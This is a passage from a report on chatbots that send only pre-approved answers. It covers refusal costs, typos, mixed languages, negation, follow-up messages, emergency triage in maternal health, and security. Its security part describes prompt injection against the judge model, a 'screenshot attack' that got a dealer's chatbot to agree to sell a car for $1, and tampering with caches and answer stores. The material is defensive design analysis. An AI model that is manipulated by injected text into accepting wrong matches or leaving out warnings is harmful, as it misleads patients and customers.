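Someone who gets no answer may ask a general chatbot or a search engine instead, but evidence on how often this happens is very thin. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that writes answers from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, it says "I don't know", gives a reason and suggests other ways to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them. The refusals helped users understand what the assistant covered, and users saw them as a sign that it was trustworthy. People who understand a service's limits may be more willing to return with a question it can answer, even if they look elsewhere this time. But these users were professionals doing research, so patients and bank customers may behave differently.

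Even without good data, a service can estimate how much this matters. Suppose it declines 30% of questions, users take half of those to a general chatbot, and the chatbot gets 10% of them wrong. Then 1.5% of all questions end in a wrong answer that the service never sees or counts in its error rate.

This also changes when the service should decline. If a wrong answer does 20 units of harm and declining does 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 95%. But if half the declined users go elsewhere and 10% of those get an equally harmful answer, each refusal does another 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1 unit of harm on average. Declining then does 2 units of harm in total, and the threshold falls to 90%. A hospital or bank could estimate these rates by asking a sample of its users, a day after a refusal, where they looked next and what they were told.

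## Misspelled, multilingual and hostile input

RAL2M's test questions were tidy sentences that a language model wrote and people cleaned up. Real users misspell drug names, mix languages and ask two things at once. Some of these habits mostly cause unnecessary fallbacks, while others cause the service to send the wrong approved answer. A few users are also hostile. Matching has a clear advantage against them because a manipulated model still can't write the reply. Most of the evidence is indirect, from general search tests or from systems that sort patients' messages.

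### Spelling errors

Typos mostly cause unnecessary fallbacks, because the search misses the right pair. For the user, this is no different from a false rejection.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, added typos to short web search questions. Ranking quality fell by about 42% with an older embedding model, Contriever, but by only 6–12% with general-purpose models built on large language models. Synonyms lowered quality by 22–27% with these newer models. A bank with a modern search model may therefore have little trouble with typos but still need many phrasings for each answer.

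Comparing short runs of letters can also help. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) notes that this method easily matches "Montegomery" to "Montgomery", which an embedding search may miss. But it can't match "OKC" to "Oklahoma City", whereas embeddings can.

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) warns that a spell checker may be inaccurate on specialist terms, which makes it riskier. If it changed a misspelling of hydroxyzine, an allergy drug, to hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, it could turn a harmless fallback into a false acceptance.

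### Dialect and mixed languages

Unfamiliar language also tends to cause fallbacks. *Domain-specific Embeddings for Question-Answering Systems*, by Martin, Pande and colleagues, describes the most direct test of matching, a chatbot for young Nigerians living with HIV. The chatbot stores more than 400 questions in English and Nigerian Pidgin, with answers that health experts wrote or revised. The researchers added local terms, such as "sweet" for HIV medication.

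They tested the search on about 50 new questions written by GPT-3.5. The search ranked the right answer first for 85.7% of them in English and 91.8% in Pidgin. That gap is only about three questions, so it doesn't show that Pidgin is easier. The Pidgin questions were translations of the English ones, not messages from users.

The chatbot did worse when young people from the target group typed their own questions. They reported that it understood 75% of 126 questions, and they were fully satisfied with 68% of the responses. The same group had helped write the store's questions, so other users might have had less success.

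This chatbot has the user, rather than a language model, confirm each match, for example by asking whether they wanted to know what HIV drugs are for and how to use them. If the user says no, it can offer the next match. It sends the fallback only when the similarity score is below 0.2, a threshold high enough to filter out messages like "how are you?"

Mixing languages within a question makes the search less accurate. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, had people rewrite English questions to include some Chinese. Average scores fell by about 12 points for embedding models trained mainly on English, by 2–7 points for multilingual ones, and by 3–7 points for cross-encoders. Cross-encoders read the question and the text together, as a judge does, so a judge may have trouble with mixed languages too.

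The alphabet matters as well. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied messages to a maternal health service in India, where 83% of the Hindi messages in their sample used Latin letters. Models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. These are averages for four strong models:

| Mistake | English | Indian languages and Nepali, native script | The same languages, Latin letters |
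|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency labelled too vague | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Emergency labelled too vague | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Emergency labelled non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |

The models more often classified a clear message as too vague when it was written in Latin letters, which in a matching service would be a false rejection. Converting these messages to native script first raised GPT-4o's overall score from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3's from 70.5 to 78.0.

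Translation can introduce errors. *ASHABot* attributes most of that chatbot's "I don't know" replies to mistakes in translation and transcription. In one case, software translated "ASHA", the title of India's community health workers, as "hope". The developers then gave the model both the Hindi question and its English translation.

### Two questions in one message

Suppose a customer writes, "How do I replace my card, and will my rent still go out on Friday?" A strict judge may falsely reject every candidate because none covers the whole message. A lenient judge may accept the answer about replacing a card, and the customer may then assume the rent will still go out on Friday.

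*A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (2026) found that model accuracy fell as the number of requests in a message rose from one to three. A small model may be enough to detect that a message contains several requests. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), a small model classified 17 of 18 messages correctly, while one more than ten times its size got none right. But 18 messages are too few to justify choosing a model.

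Splitting a message and matching each part separately can remove information that the answer depends on. If a patient writes, "Can I take ibuprofen? I'm on blood pressure tablets," the first sentence alone would match a general answer about ibuprofen. The service should therefore give the judge the whole message each time.

### Negation

"Which cards charge a fee abroad?" and "Which cards don't charge a fee abroad?" need opposite answers, but their embeddings are very similar. Negation therefore tends to cause false acceptances.

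van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested this with pairs of texts that differ only in a negation, and one question for each text. A model had to rank the right text first for both questions, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Model | Type | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2, used in the HIV chatbot | Embedding | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Embedding | 22.6% |
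| GritLM-7B, the best embedding model | Embedding | 39.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Language model reading both texts | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | Language model reading both texts | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Language model reading both texts | 77.3% |

Many embedding models did worse than guessing because they tended to rank the same text first for both questions. A strong judge can correct many of these mistakes, but a small one like those in RAL2M may miss them. The language models in this test are old, and current ones would probably do better.

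Newer embedding models still have trouble with negation. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated statements to five collections. On one of them, the search quality of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent embedding model, fell by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice as much as that of traditional keyword search.

### Missing context from earlier messages

After asking about debit card fees, a customer might write, "And for a credit card?" A service that reads only the latest message could match this to an answer about applying for a credit card, which would be a false acceptance. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example "Yes, that's right", which means nothing without the earlier messages. If the service ignores those messages, this reply should lead to the fallback.

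*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured the problem in semantic caches, using conversations in which the subject had changed. A cache that relied on similarity alone gave unsafe answers to between 26.0% and 51.5% of questions. In the worst case, where the source documents had also changed, checking the supporting evidence cut unsafe answers from 51.5% to 1.5% of questions. But the cache then answered only 2.0% of questions, so three-quarters of the answers it sent were still unsafe.

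A less drastic remedy is to include earlier messages in the search. *ContextCache* (2025) reports 10.9% higher precision and 14.8% higher recall than an ordinary cache on 1,000 test questions. A matching service could also show the stored question before the answer, so the customer can see whether it matched a follow-up such as "And for a credit card?" correctly.

### Emergencies that sound routine

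A woman who is 34 weeks pregnant might ask, "Is it normal that the baby is quiet today?" The store might have an answer, written for early pregnancy, that it's normal not to feel the baby move yet. A judge might accept it because the wording fits well. This false acceptance would be especially dangerous because reduced movement late in pregnancy can be an emergency.

A health service should check each message for emergencies before it searches its approved answers. The chatbot described in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) does this and sends an expert-written message if it detects one. Its rules depend on the stage of pregnancy. For example, it treats a severe headache with vision changes as a crisis during pregnancy but as needing same-day care after the birth. On a test set of 150 messages, the check caught 86.7% of the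 emergencies.

Noora Health, a non-profit organisation whose nurses answer over 50,000 medical questions a month in India, has tested several ways to detect emergencies in messages. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 427 real messages, including 147 emergencies. A model given a list of danger signs caught 56.5% of the emergencies, and the same model given detailed rules from clinicians caught 83.7%.

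The version Noora now uses caught 81.0%, which is not reliably different. The model only picks out details such as the stage of pregnancy and any of 184 listed symptoms, and ordinary software applies the rules. Staff can trace each mistake to a missing rule or a misread symptom, and clinicians have added 48 rules since launch without changing the model's instructions.

It still missed about 28 of the 147 emergencies, and judging by the reported scores, almost 40% of its alarms were false. Noora's nurses can correct both kinds of mistake. A matching service without nurses would need another safeguard, such as a list of danger signs in every approved answer about pregnancy symptoms.

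### What a hostile user can achieve

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its instructions. The user may write it or copy it from someone else. The software developer Simon Willison recommends assuming that anyone who gets such text into a model's input controls everything the model does next.

An attacker might get a matching service's judge to accept the wrong candidate, or word a message so that the search finds a different one. But the software can send only an approved answer or the fallback, so nobody can make it compose an insult, a discount or new medical advice.

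*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of design the "action-selector" pattern. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions, and the results never go back to the model. In the paper's example, a furniture shop's chatbot compares each message with a list of permitted requests and carries out the closest one if it is similar enough.

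The pattern also limits what they call a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets a chatbot to say something embarrassing and publishes it. They cite coverage of a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet for $1.

The researchers acknowledge that the shop's chatbot would block a reasonable request that nobody had foreseen. They also note that hostile text could still manipulate the similarity score, so the design is safe only if every action on the list is safe. They recommend combining several patterns, because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

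In another of their examples, a chatbot that displays only extracts from a medicine's leaflet can't invent text, but a user could manipulate it into leaving out a warning. A matching service has an advantage here because it sends the entire approved answer, including any warning that staff put in it.

An approved answer can become a false promise if it appears under the wrong question. "Yes, this is free for all customers" might be true of replacement cards but not of international transfers. A screenshot could embarrass the bank, and a customer who relied on the answer might have a claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada. Staff can reduce this risk by writing answers that name their subject, such as "Replacement debit cards are free."

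### What remains exposed

| Exposed part | What could happen | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Answer store | Someone alters an answer that many people receive | Restricted write access, a second approver, signed answers |
| Update process | Hostile messages influence what staff add or change | Staff check the original messages and log every change |
| Cache of accepted matches | One wrong match reaches later users | Expiry dates, fresh judgement, staff review before sharing |
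| Judge | It accepts an answer that doesn't fit | User text kept apart from instructions, fixed verdicts, log reviews |
| Questions and logs | Private details leak | Removal of personal details, limited access, early deletion |

The store of approved answers needs the most protection, because the software treats everything in it as approved. A digital signature can reveal tampering. When staff approve an entry, a separate system uses a secret key to compute a code from the question, its phrasings, the answer and the expiry date. The service checks this code before sending the answer and uses the fallback if anything has changed. Signing the answer alone wouldn't be enough, because someone could attach it to a different question. A signature can't show that the answer was right when staff approved it.

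Hostile feedback could mislead the staff who edit Ask A Question's cards, because the service also uses language models to summarise users' feedback and point out missing content. Ravinutala claims that sending approved cards unchanged means "no more stressing about jailbreaks and prompt injections", which is reasonable only for the text that users receive.

A cache can spread a mistake from one user to many. *Similarity Is Not Validity* points out that a tampered reply in a semantic cache goes straight to the user, whereas a tampered passage in a RAG system first passes through a model. The paper's defence blocked 82.0–98.2% of tampered entries, depending on the type of attack, while wrongly rejecting 5% of good matches. In a matching service, a cache that stores only links to approved answers can't spread invented text. But if it saves accepted matches automatically, as Krites does, it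 could give later users the wrong answer after a single manipulated verdict.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, propose checking whether the conditions behind a cached reply still hold, such as whether the user has permission to see it. An average score can hide a serious conflict. If nine conditions match perfectly and a tenth doesn't match at all, the average mismatch is only 0.1. Their system has separate rules that block direct reuse whenever they detect an explicit contradiction. A matching service could use similar rules to reject matches that its judge accepts.

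The judge needs such backup because it reads text that users control. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that model judges can still be manipulated, and that how well they resist varies widely with the prompt template. Developers should clearly mark the user's message as text to assess, and the software should treat anything other than a valid verdict as a rejection. Neither step guarantees a correct verdict, so staff should still review a sample of accepted matches.

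Approved answers don't protect the privacy of users' questions. Martin and colleagues ran their embedding model on their own servers because questions about HIV are sensitive. A service that uses an outside model can remove personal details before sending it a question, as Wells Fargo does with Fargo. It should also remove them before adding a user's wording to the store, since a list of near matches could show that wording to someone else.
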